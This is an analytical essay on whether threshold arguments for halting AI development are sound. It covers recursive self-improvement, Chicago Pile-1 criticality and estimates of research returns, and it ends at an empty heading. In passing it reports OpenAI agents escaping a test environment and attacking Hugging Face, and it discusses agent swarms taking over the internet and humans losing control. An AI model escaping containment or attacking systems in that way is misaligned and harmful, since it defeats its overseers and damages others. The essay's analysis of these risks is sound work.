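# Threshold Arguments for Halting AI Development: When They Are Sound

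## What a threshold argument for a halt claims

A threshold argument for a halt is an argument that people should stop developing a technology because a capability passing some level would bring catastrophe. Its proponents usually add that nobody can tell when that level is near, so development has to stop before reaching it. In 2026 the technology is artificial intelligence, and the capability they name most often is recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI to build better AI, which then builds still better AI.

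Geoff Ralston made a short version of the argument in November in *Stop!* (2026), a plea to everyone who builds frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. He wrote that RSI could produce models so powerful that people can no longer understand, test or control them, and that nobody is close to having clear evidence that such models would be safe. Because people might never regain control once they lost it, he argued that the builders should stop before they reach that point.

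*Stop AI Now*, a post from David Krueger's newsletter The Real AI, develops the reasoning by comparing AI development to a runaway train heading for a cliff whose position nobody knows. It argues that progress could jump, for instance if researchers found much better learning algorithms. Stopping would be slow, because the United States would have to decide to stop, then reach an agreement with China, then bring in the rest of the world. It is also getting harder as AI companies grow richer and AI works its way into society. The post therefore calls for braking at once and hoping that the train stops in time.

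### The calls of September 2026

The argument reached a wide public in September 2026, when the heads of the companies that train frontier models called for restraint themselves. They had been moving towards this since the summer. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in the company's *When AI builds itself* that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In late July Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested that developers might have to slow down so that society could catch up, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies petitioned the US government to help pace automated AI development. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing forward at all costs "absurd" in a post quoted in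 Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on safety has time to keep up. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic's hands. Even if true, that charge concerns Amodei's motives and does not weaken his argument.

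Amodei thinks the idea of a pause made little sense in 2023, but he gave two reasons for slowing down now. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it had become better at building the next generation of AI. His second reason was an incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. He considered this a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. He thought a more capable swarm of agents with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic damage.

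RSI became the named danger point partly because it seemed close. Some executives put it three to five years away, according to a Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg ran as *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). In November the evaluation group METR found that AI was raising the rate of AI progress at Anthropic by about 70%. In *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026), Olle Häggström took this as a sign that RSI was much nearer than people had believed. RSI also suits a threshold argument because it is a feedback loop, so a small gain at the start could grow into a large one. Favaro and Clark describe how the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. They add that people might lack the tools to tell whether this was happening.

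The term RSI, however, covers different degrees of automation. Amodei writes that RSI is already starting to happen across the industry. Anthropic's Favaro and Clark, who define it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, write "We are not there yet". The two statements are consistent if Amodei means RSI in general, since Favaro and Clark mean full RSI, which happens without human involvement. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, while people still chose which problems to work on. If any use of AI to speed up AI research counted as the dangerous level, the world would already have passed it and survived. Anyone who treats RSI as the danger point must therefore mean full RSI, or some speed of improvement on the way to it.

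### Halting, pausing and pacing

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but Reuters then reported that the heads of the leading laboratories had called for a "pause". In a sequel on 30 November, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland quoted and disputed that line in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

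A halt stops development with no fixed end. A pause stops it for a set time or until some condition is met, and Anthropic's authors point out that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. A pause can be quite limited. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving defends one in which a single company stops research on capabilities, moves its staff to alignment (the work of giving AI the aims its developers intend) and to products, and resumes training if its rivals do not follow. Pacing slows development without stopping it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it more exactly as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. In his introduction to the Institute for Progress's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, the blogger Noah Smith says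 the most pressing question in the debate over pacing is whether to curb recursive self-improvement (RSI).

These words don't specify what should stop. Most people who want a halt want to stop superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than humans) or the general-purpose research that leads to it. Ralston, for example, would keep self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

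The main positions at the end of 2026 are these:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want a halt because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone whoever builds it.
- Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants an international ban because he sees no technical way to control superintelligence and thinks that a ban will soon become impossible to enforce, as he argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).
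- Häggström, a mathematician, also wants a full stop, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he likened pacing to driving somewhat slower in fog near the Grand Canyon.
- Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, as a first step towards an international agreement to slow down.
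- Amodei, Altman and Musk want pacing.
- Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, rejects both camps in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), where he calls Amodei's appeal "dubious" and Yudkowsky's thesis "extremely incorrect".

President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, as The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026).

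### The five premises

Those who argue for a halt from an unseen threshold rarely set out every step. Written in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Existence: some capability of AI has a critical level, a value at which a small further increase causes a large change in outcome.
2. Nearness: development, if it goes on, will reach that level.
3. Blindness: nobody will recognise the level in time to stop short of it.
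4. Severity: passing the level is catastrophic and irreversible.
5. Remedy: if the first four premises are true, a halt is better than the alternatives.

The conclusion is that development should halt now.

An argument is valid when nobody can consistently accept all its premises and reject its conclusion. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. A threshold argument is valid once we add to its five premises the uncontroversial assumption that people should take the best course open to them, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true.

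The fifth premise needs its "if", because simply asserting that a halt is better than the alternatives would assume the conclusion and make the other four premises unnecessary. The first four premises describe a danger, and the fifth connects it to a policy. Most of the practical questions are also about the fifth premise: what would be lost by halting, whether other countries would join, and whether a milder policy would be enough.

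Blindness, the premise that nobody can tell where the level is, and nearness, the premise that it is close, seem to conflict. They are consistent, because one can be confident that a level lies somewhere on the path without knowing at which step. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that nobody understands what carried humans past the threshold to general intelligence, so nobody can look at a modern AI and tell how far it is from the same point. It adds that a model three or four times larger might be enough, or that the step might take a different architecture and a decade of scientific work. Blindness does rule out any precise claim of nearness, so a person who holds both premises can say that the level may be close but should be wary of saying that it is two years off.

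That "may" applies to the whole argument. *Stop AI Now* allows that there might be no cliff at all, and Ralston grants that nobody knows for sure whether the models will take control. So in practice each premise has a probability. Suppose someone gives existence an 80% chance, and gives nearness, blindness and severity 80% each on the assumption that the premises before them hold. The chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so modest doubts about each premise add up to a large doubt about the four together. A 41% chance of irreversible catastrophe could still justify a halt, and perhaps a far smaller chance could too. But the remedy premise then has to be that a halt is better than taking that risk, which is a stronger claim than that a halt is better than certain disaster.

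### What happens when a premise fails

If a premise is false, the argument is unsound, but its conclusion may still be true for another reason. The clearest example is the premise that a critical level exists. Without one, danger could rise steadily with capability, and developers could weigh the added risk of each step against its benefits and stop when the risk was greater. Yudkowsky and Soares would still want a halt. In their supplement, they argue that critical levels probably exist but that their case doesn't depend on them. It requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans, whether quickly or slowly. Thresholds matter to them because a threshold would leave less time to react. Showing that AI has no critical level would therefore refute the threshold argument but not theirs.

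If nearness fails, a halt today gives up benefits to avoid a danger that development was not going to reach, and money spent on preparation would do more good. If blindness fails, developers can continue and stop just short of the danger. *Stop AI Now* says that many people in AI safety favour something like this, because more advanced models are better subjects for safety research and can help with it. It objects that the plan works only if people know where the precipice is, they brake before it, and nobody disables the brakes in the meantime. Only the first condition concerns blindness. The other two could fail even if the dangerous level were known, so good measurement would weaken the case for a halt but not eliminate it.

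The severity premise requires harm that is both catastrophic and irreversible. If people could repair the damage, they might learn from it and try again, as they have after most industrial accidents. An irreversible change that did little harm would not justify a halt. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but an economy can recover from damage on that scale, so his example supports the severity premise only together with his further claim that the damage would keep growing as AI became more powerful.

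Finally, a halt could be the wrong response even if the first four premises describe the danger correctly. Writers at Anthropic warn that a slowdown which lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe, and that one company pausing alone would mainly change who is in front. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), makes the more radical objection that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk (a risk of human extinction or comparably permanent ruin). It also argues that a pause now would probably bring a long slump in AI investment that is hard to reverse, so even a temporary stop might become a lasting one.

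Amodei hopes for an extra year or two "before models reach critical levels of capability", so he seems to accept the premises of existence and nearness, and he takes the loss of control seriously. He disagrees with Häggström about blindness and remedy, because he expects outside evaluators to be able to confirm that companies have made their models safe, and he believes AI can be built safely.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

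People use the word "threshold" for three different things, and an argument can go wrong by moving between them.

A critical level is a claimed fact about the world. An undisputed example is the nuclear chain reaction in uranium, which dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron and runs away if it leads to more than one. This was true before any physicist measured it. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a rule that a company or government sets in advance and can later rewrite. It requires safeguards or a stop when a model passes a chosen level of capability.

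"Threshold" can also mean a level of risk that somebody judges unacceptable. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, with a 1% risk of killing the passenger and his family. The passenger refuses because 1% is too much for five minutes. Estimates of the risk from AI are far higher. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of such an event within a decade at more than 10%. Either figure could persuade someone that AI development should stop. But neither is tied to a critical level of capability, and someone could accept either and still believe that the danger builds up gradually.

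An announcement by OpenAI shows how the meanings can get mixed up. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 the company said it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models, critical being the most dangerous rating in its own safety policy. It does not follow that an irreversible catastrophe may already have begun. That inference combines the claim that the model may have passed the critical threshold with the claim that passing the critical threshold is catastrophic and irreversible, but the first is about a rating in a company document and the second is about a level in the world. To repair the argument, one would have to show that OpenAI drew its line exactly where the critical level lies, which nobody who accepts the blindness premise can claim to know.

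The same mistake can be made in the other direction. Senator Bernie Sanders has backed a bill to ban superintelligence, and according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), AI already in use has the traits that the bill would prohibit. If that is right, the bill's line is in the wrong place. It would still be a mistake to conclude, because systems past that line are harmless, that AI has no critical level or that the level is far off.

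## How a small increase can set off a runaway process

Yudkowsky and Soares call the large change at a critical level a threshold effect, and they explain it with the nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it usually releases two or three neutrons. Some escape or hit something inert, while others split more uranium atoms. Physicists write k for the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that split another. Adding uranium raises k smoothly. The reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1, even though, as *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* points out, the neutrons behave no differently when k passes 1.

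The effect is large because the process repeats. If each generation of neutrons is k times the size of the one before, after n generations the population is kⁿ times its original size.

| k | Size after 10 generations | Size after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.001 | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 21,000 |

After ten generations, a population with k = 1.01 is only about 22% larger than one with k = 0.99, but after a thousand it is almost 500 million times larger. The time people have to respond therefore depends heavily on how long a generation lasts, and could be a second or a century even when k is known to be above 1. Epidemics follow the same arithmetic. A disease spreads while each case infects more than one other person on average, and dies out when the average is below one.

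A good safety record below the critical level is also weak evidence of safety above it. Physicists built thirty experimental piles of uranium and graphite before the first one that could sustain a reaction. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) warns against assuming that a pile of 57 layers will behave much like a pile of 56. Natural uranium ore doesn't undergo a runaway reaction either, but engineers can change the conditions, for instance by slowing the neutrons. The blog post *Don't Worry* compares trust in the natural state with the belief that AI will remain safe because it is too unreliable to improve itself. The comparison is a fair warning against relying on the record alone, but it gives no reason to think that AI has a critical level.

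### How Chicago Pile-1 passed the critical level

In late 1942 a group led by the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi built Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, in a squash court beneath the stands of a university stadium. They stacked graphite bricks, many of them holding lumps of uranium, in layers about four inches thick. The pile had no radiation shielding or cooling system. As it neared the critical size, the builders kept k below 1 with strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons.

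Fermi knew roughly the critical size from theory and from smaller piles. But according to the US Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), measurements taken before the pile was half complete showed that it would become self-sustaining at a smaller size than its designers had expected. This error was dangerous because a crew that trusted the design alone could have stacked bricks past the critical layer without knowing it.

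The measurements worked because the neutron count in a pile rises noticeably well before k reaches 1. Uranium atoms occasionally split on their own, so the pile always has some neutrons. Below the critical level, each of these neutrons starts a chain that dies out. The average chain contains 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. The count therefore rises more and more steeply as k approaches 1, and one divided by the count falls towards zero.

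In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, Fermi (1952) reported that a standard piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile registered 42 counts a minute when the pile had 15 layers, 1,940 at 47 layers and 12,400 at 54. A larger pile would have given a higher count anyway, so he divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count. The result fell from 390 to 52 to 9.5. The curve through these points reached zero at about the 56th layer, and the builders stopped at the 57th.

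On 2 December Fermi had the last cadmium rod pulled out in steps, mostly of six inches or a foot. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as he had predicted. In mid-afternoon he ordered the rod out another foot and told the others that this time the count would keep climbing. It climbed for 28 minutes, until the pile was producing about half a watt and a safety rod went back in.

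Any one of the cadmium strips was enough to stop the reaction. The group had also prepared for their ordinary controls to fail. One physicist stood by with an axe to cut the rope holding up an emergency rod, and three others waited above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it. The automatic rod had already dropped once that morning because someone had set its trigger too low.

### Delayed neutrons and the second critical level

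All these precautions assumed that people would have time to use them. They had it because of a detail of nuclear physics. About 99.35% of the neutrons from splitting uranium-235 are prompt, which means that they appear at once, and a prompt generation lasts about a thousandth of a second. The other 0.65% are delayed neutrons, which the fragments of the split atoms emit about 13 seconds later on average. *Changes In Reactor Power With Time* (2004), a chapter from a training course on Canada's CANDU reactors, works out the average generation time for all neutrons together:

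0.9935 × 0.001 s + 0.0065 × 13 s ≈ 0.085 s

A very small share of slow neutrons thus makes the average generation 85 times longer.

When k is slightly above 1, the reactor period, which is the time power takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), equals the generation time divided by k − 1. Power doubles in about 0.69 of a period. With all the cadmium out, Chicago Pile-1 had a k of about 1.0006, so its period should have been 0.085/0.0006, or about 142 seconds, and its power should have doubled every 98 seconds. With prompt neutrons alone, the period would have been 0.001/0.0006, or 1.7 seconds, and the power would have doubled every 1.2 seconds. The CANDU chapter does the same calculation for k = 1.0005, with the average generation time rounded up to 0.1 seconds, and gets periods of 200 seconds and 2 seconds.

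CANDU figures fit a graphite pile only approximately, and accounts differ on how fast the pile's radioactivity actually rose. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says it doubled every two minutes throughout the 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000 times. Fermi wrote that the intensity doubled roughly every minute with the cadmium fully out, and he gave two minutes as the relaxation time (another name for the period). On either account, the operators had minutes to act. With prompt neutrons alone, a 16,000-fold rise would have taken about 16 seconds.

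Fermi had calculated beforehand that the power would take some minutes to double. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the project, checked the calculation and concluded that there would be "ample time for adjustments", as he recalled in a memoir quoted in the University of Chicago's *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction* (2017).

The delay protects a reactor only while the reaction needs the delayed neutrons to keep going. Once k passes about 1.0065, 0.9935 × k exceeds 1 and prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. Physicists call this prompt criticality. Chicago Pile-1 went about a tenth of the way from k = 1 to this level. The Chernobyl reactor went well past it in 1986, and its power rose to an estimated 100 times the normal maximum in less than two seconds.

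The time to react runs out gradually as k approaches prompt criticality. The Department of Energy's *Stable Period Equation* (1993), a page from a handbook for reactor staff, explains that neutron behaviour doesn't change dramatically at that point and that the period changes regularly on either side of it. A standard approximation for lower values of k puts the period at 13 seconds × (1.0065 − k)/(k − 1), which gives about two minutes at k = 1.0006, 15 seconds at 1.003 and a little over 2 seconds at 1.0055. The handbook warns that a reactor is likely to suffer damage if it merely approaches prompt criticality. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* therefore makes the threshold sound too sharp when it describes the 0.65% as the margin between a working reactor and one that explodes. Operators of TRIGA research reactors deliberately pulse them past prompt criticality, which the IAEA, the United Nations'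 nuclear agency, says their specially designed fuel makes possible.

Chicago Pile-1 therefore had a perfectly sharp critical level that was harmless to pass with care, and a higher, less sharp one that was more dangerous. Someone who claims that a technology has a critical level still has to show that passing that particular level causes the damage.

### Four conditions for a safe approach

Suppose that someone had called for a halt in November 1942 on the grounds that the pile was nearing a critical level. They would have been right that the level existed and that it was near. But the blindness premise was false, because the neutron counts located the level in advance. The severity premise was false too, at least for k = 1, because the operators could reverse the reaction and at half a watt it did no harm. A real threshold does not by itself call for a halt. Four conditions made this one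 safe to approach:

1. Prediction: a tested theory gave the approximate position of the level and described what would happen beyond it.
2. Measurement: an instrument showed how close the pile was, and its signal grew stronger as the level came nearer.
3. Reversal: the operators could bring k back below 1 after passing it.
4. Time: the reaction grew slowly enough for them to do so.

Each condition made up for weaknesses in the others. Measurement corrected the designers' estimate of the critical size. Reversal would have been little use without time, since even very fast shutdown systems take about a second to work. One of the four conditions can be missing if something else takes its place, as the fuel does in a TRIGA reactor, where no operator could react quickly enough.

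Even with all four, Fermi was taking a risk. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* grants that he could have been wrong, because some unknown effect that appeared only at higher intensities might have raised k faster than anyone could pour in cadmium. Nuclear physicists did meet such surprises. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954 had three times its expected yield because its designers had believed that one form of lithium in the fuel was inert. The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* quotes the official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission, who called the Chicago experiment a "gamble" that risked a catastrophe in a densely populated area. Compton did not ask the university's president for permission, because he thought the president would have to refuse. His decision is easier to defend because the worst plausible outcome was contaminating part of a city in wartime.

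Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Fermi's pile was safe without inspectors or rulebooks because he knew the laws that governed it, and that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. They imagine people without a theory using the same bricks and disagreeing about where the danger begins. One character takes the disagreement as a reason to carry on, and another replies that it should make them more worried. The second character has the better argument, because the danger is no further away when people don't know where it begins.

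Still, poor understanding most directly weakens prediction, and the other conditions can still be partly met. A crew that knew nothing about neutrons but had the same counter would have seen its readings rise from 42 to 12,400, with steeper rises towards the end. They might have become alarmed before the 56th layer, but they would not have known what to do, or that cadmium would help. Whether AI meets the four conditions has to be judged separately for each one.

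### Feedback thresholds and missing-piece thresholds

A chain reaction has a feedback threshold. The output of each round is the input to the next, and above the threshold each round produces more than the last. AI that builds better AI might have such a threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a system that needs several components and takes off only when the last one is in place, which is a missing-piece threshold. They suggest that poor long-term memory or an inability to keep learning may be holding back today's AIs, and that something could "click" once developers fix this.

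Crossing a missing-piece threshold can produce a sudden jump in ability without starting a process that keeps growing. For example, a combination lock with four dials stays shut when three are set correctly and opens when the fourth is set, and nothing further happens. A feedback process just past its critical level, by contrast, can grow so slowly that at first nobody notices a jump.

The two kinds of threshold also differ in how much warning they give. In a feedback process with a steady input, such as the stray neutrons in a pile, the response grows as k approaches 1, so an observer who records it can estimate where the level is. With a missing piece, performance may stay flat until the last component is in place. Counting the components still missing would require a complete list of the necessary ones, and therefore a kind of theory that the observer of a feedback process can partly do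 without. The blindness premise is therefore easier to defend for missing pieces.

Real cases can be less regular than either of these. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay describes cascades, in which one advance makes a different one possible, as farming led to trade, debt records and then writing. He treats a chain reaction as an unusually regular cascade, in which the same step repeats with the same k. In an irregular cascade each step has its own k, so a measurement at one step may be a poor guide to the next.

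Adding a missing piece can also set off a feedback process. If long-term memory were all an AI lacked to do research by itself, gaining it could raise the rate at which AI improves AI from well below the critical level to well above it in one step. Fermi could stop near k = 1 because each layer of bricks raised k only slightly. If he had been forced to add thirty layers at a time, he would have had far less warning from his neutron counts, and his first step past k = 1 could have taken him past prompt criticality too.

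## Whether AI that improves AI has a critical level

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design machines would set off a runaway process. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Thorstad 2024, *Against the singularity hypothesis*).

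Good's conclusion needs a further premise. If each machine's improvement on its predecessor were half the size of the one before, the improvements would never stop, but they would add up to only twice the first. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the premise that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by the problem's resistance to further improvement. Neither measured how quickly that resistance grows. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) turned this into a question that data can at least roughly answer.

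### The returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. By software they mean everything except the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the amount of work needed for each doubling.

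They express this with a single number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. (A gain in ability counts as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's intellectual output as doubled efficiency would.) It follows that total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of efficiency, and the work that each doubling takes grows by the same factor. Since the workforce has doubled in the meantime, the time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is:

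2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last, but there are twice as many researchers, so it takes 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.8, it takes 2.38 times as much work and therefore 1.19 times as long. At r = 1, work and workforce grow equally, so every doubling takes the same time. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for the first ten |
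|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14 months | 54 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 11 hours | 2.7 months |

Below r = 1, the process "fizzles", as Eth and Davidson put it. Above r = 1, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period, about 9.2 months at r = 1.2. That cannot happen in practice, because r must fall to zero as software approaches the best the hardware allows. How far progress would get before then depends on how distant that limit is, which nobody knows.

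The value r = 1 is a critical level in the same mathematical sense as k = 1 in a uranium pile, but progress just above and just below r = 1 differs little at first. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about 12 months at r = 0.95 and 9 months at r = 1.05. The gap would become large only if the process continued for many more doublings.

A threshold argument needs a critical level of some capability, but r is a property of the research problem, which developers do not raise by training a better model. A better model raises the share of the research that AI can do. To include this in the calculation, let a be the weight of AI labour in research, so that doubling software efficiency multiplies research effort by 2^a. The weight is 0 when people do everything and 1 when AI does. Progress then accelerates by itself when a × r is greater than 1. If r is 1.5, the critical level of a is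 0.67, when people still do a substantial part of the work. If r is 1.2, it is 0.83. If r is below 1, no amount of automation is enough.

So for recursive self-improvement, the existence premise depends largely on whether r will still be above 1 when AI can do most of the research.

Automating AI research could do harm even if r is low. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency had been doubling about every six months. They point out that the chips needed to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they guess that so many new researchers might immediately cut the doubling time to a month or two. Even at r = 0.7, if the first doubling took one month, software efficiency would improve 30-fold in a little under a year, which they compare with recent yearly progress from software, chips and spending combined. In that case, AI would advance about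 as fast as before, but starting from systems that could already do all AI research.

### Estimates of r

Human researchers have improved software for decades, so one can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the effort behind it. Across algorithms in general, efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson caution that this estimate is very uncertain.

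Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, has made more careful estimates. Its central estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other software, its central estimates were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for AIs that learn by trial and error (measured by how much data they need), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

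Eth and Davidson argue that these estimates miss improvements made after training, which could as much as double r, and new abilities, which could double it again. Including both gives a range of roughly 1 to 4. But this progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and some of it may have depended on that growth. For the case where hardware stays fixed, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

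That range includes the critical value. It also rests largely on judgement, since the upward adjustments are guesses. Even the image recognition estimate, the most relevant of Epoch's, is consistent with a value below 1, and it concerns the cost of training a system, whereas the feedback in the model depends on the cost of running one. Eth and Davidson call an explosion "at least decently likely" and say that nobody can be confident either way, which seems a fair reading of their numbers. A later model by Davidson and Houlden adds the distance to the limits of software and the diminishing returns from having many researchers work in parallel, both of which the simple calculation leaves out.

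### Scarce chips and stubborn tasks

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number. A million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use the chips. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that research output is the square root of their product. Doubling labour alone then raises output by only 41%, which in effect halves r. Eth and Davidson's final range is also half their earlier one.

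They have several replies. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Small experiments can also stand in for big ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labour could also design better experiments and stop bad ones early.

Which side is right depends on how well labour can substitute for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two economic models. Labour could readily replace computing power in the first, but not in the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, so the data did not settle the question. Companies would also keep buying chips, which makes acceleration more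 likely than it would be if hardware were fixed.

Training time is a related obstacle, because a new frontier model can take months to train and cannot start work until it is trained. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each gain to train faster. For instance, a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency could allow runs that take a third of the time and still have ten times the effective size. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

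Tasks that resist automation could have a larger effect. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the slowest parts of a process limit its overall speed. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old pace, research would go only ten times as fast. Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic when Claude began to write most of the company's code.

But the limit rises as automation spreads. It is tenfold at 90%, a hundredfold at 99% and a thousandfold at 99.9%, so automating the last few tasks raises it far more than automating all the earlier ones. If an essential task stayed at human speed, better AI would eventually stop speeding up research, and progress could not accelerate by itself however high r was. The critical level would then be full automation, a missing-piece threshold that starts a feedback process. A gradual approach gives the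 least warning with this combination.

### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He objects mainly to the growth it assumes, because many things grow explosively for a while and then level off. In 1960, a well-known model fitted to the growth of the time predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad therefore thinks that anyone who predicts sustained explosive growth needs strong evidence for it.

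He argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014 (Moore's law), but only because the industry made up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity with far more labour and money.

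He is right about the trend, but r already includes it, and his chip figures imply a high r. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose about eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of output. Davidson's estimates of r for computing hardware are 5 and 7, though he and Eth suspect these are somewhat too high. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an r far above 1, which did not lead to runaway progress in chips because chips were not doing the research.

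Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Whether the gains look linear depends partly on the scale. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten. Still, he has a point about intelligence, which has no agreed unit. Eth and Davidson avoid the problem by defining a doubling by its effect on research output, but that is hard to measure too.

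Thorstad's best argument is about extrapolation. Chalmers supported his premise with the example of Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater ability as a designer led to the computer. Thorstad replies that a single observation from the early days of a field is weak evidence about growth rates many rounds of improvement later. Estimates of r are also weak evidence about its later values, because they come from human research on much weaker systems and r must eventually fall.

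This makes a confident prediction of an explosion unreasonable, but it does not show that r is below 1 now. A threshold argument also requires a weaker claim than the hypothesis Thorstad rejects. It requires only that r stay above 1 until AI becomes uncontrollable, even if growth levels off soon afterwards.

### AI's part in AI research in 2026

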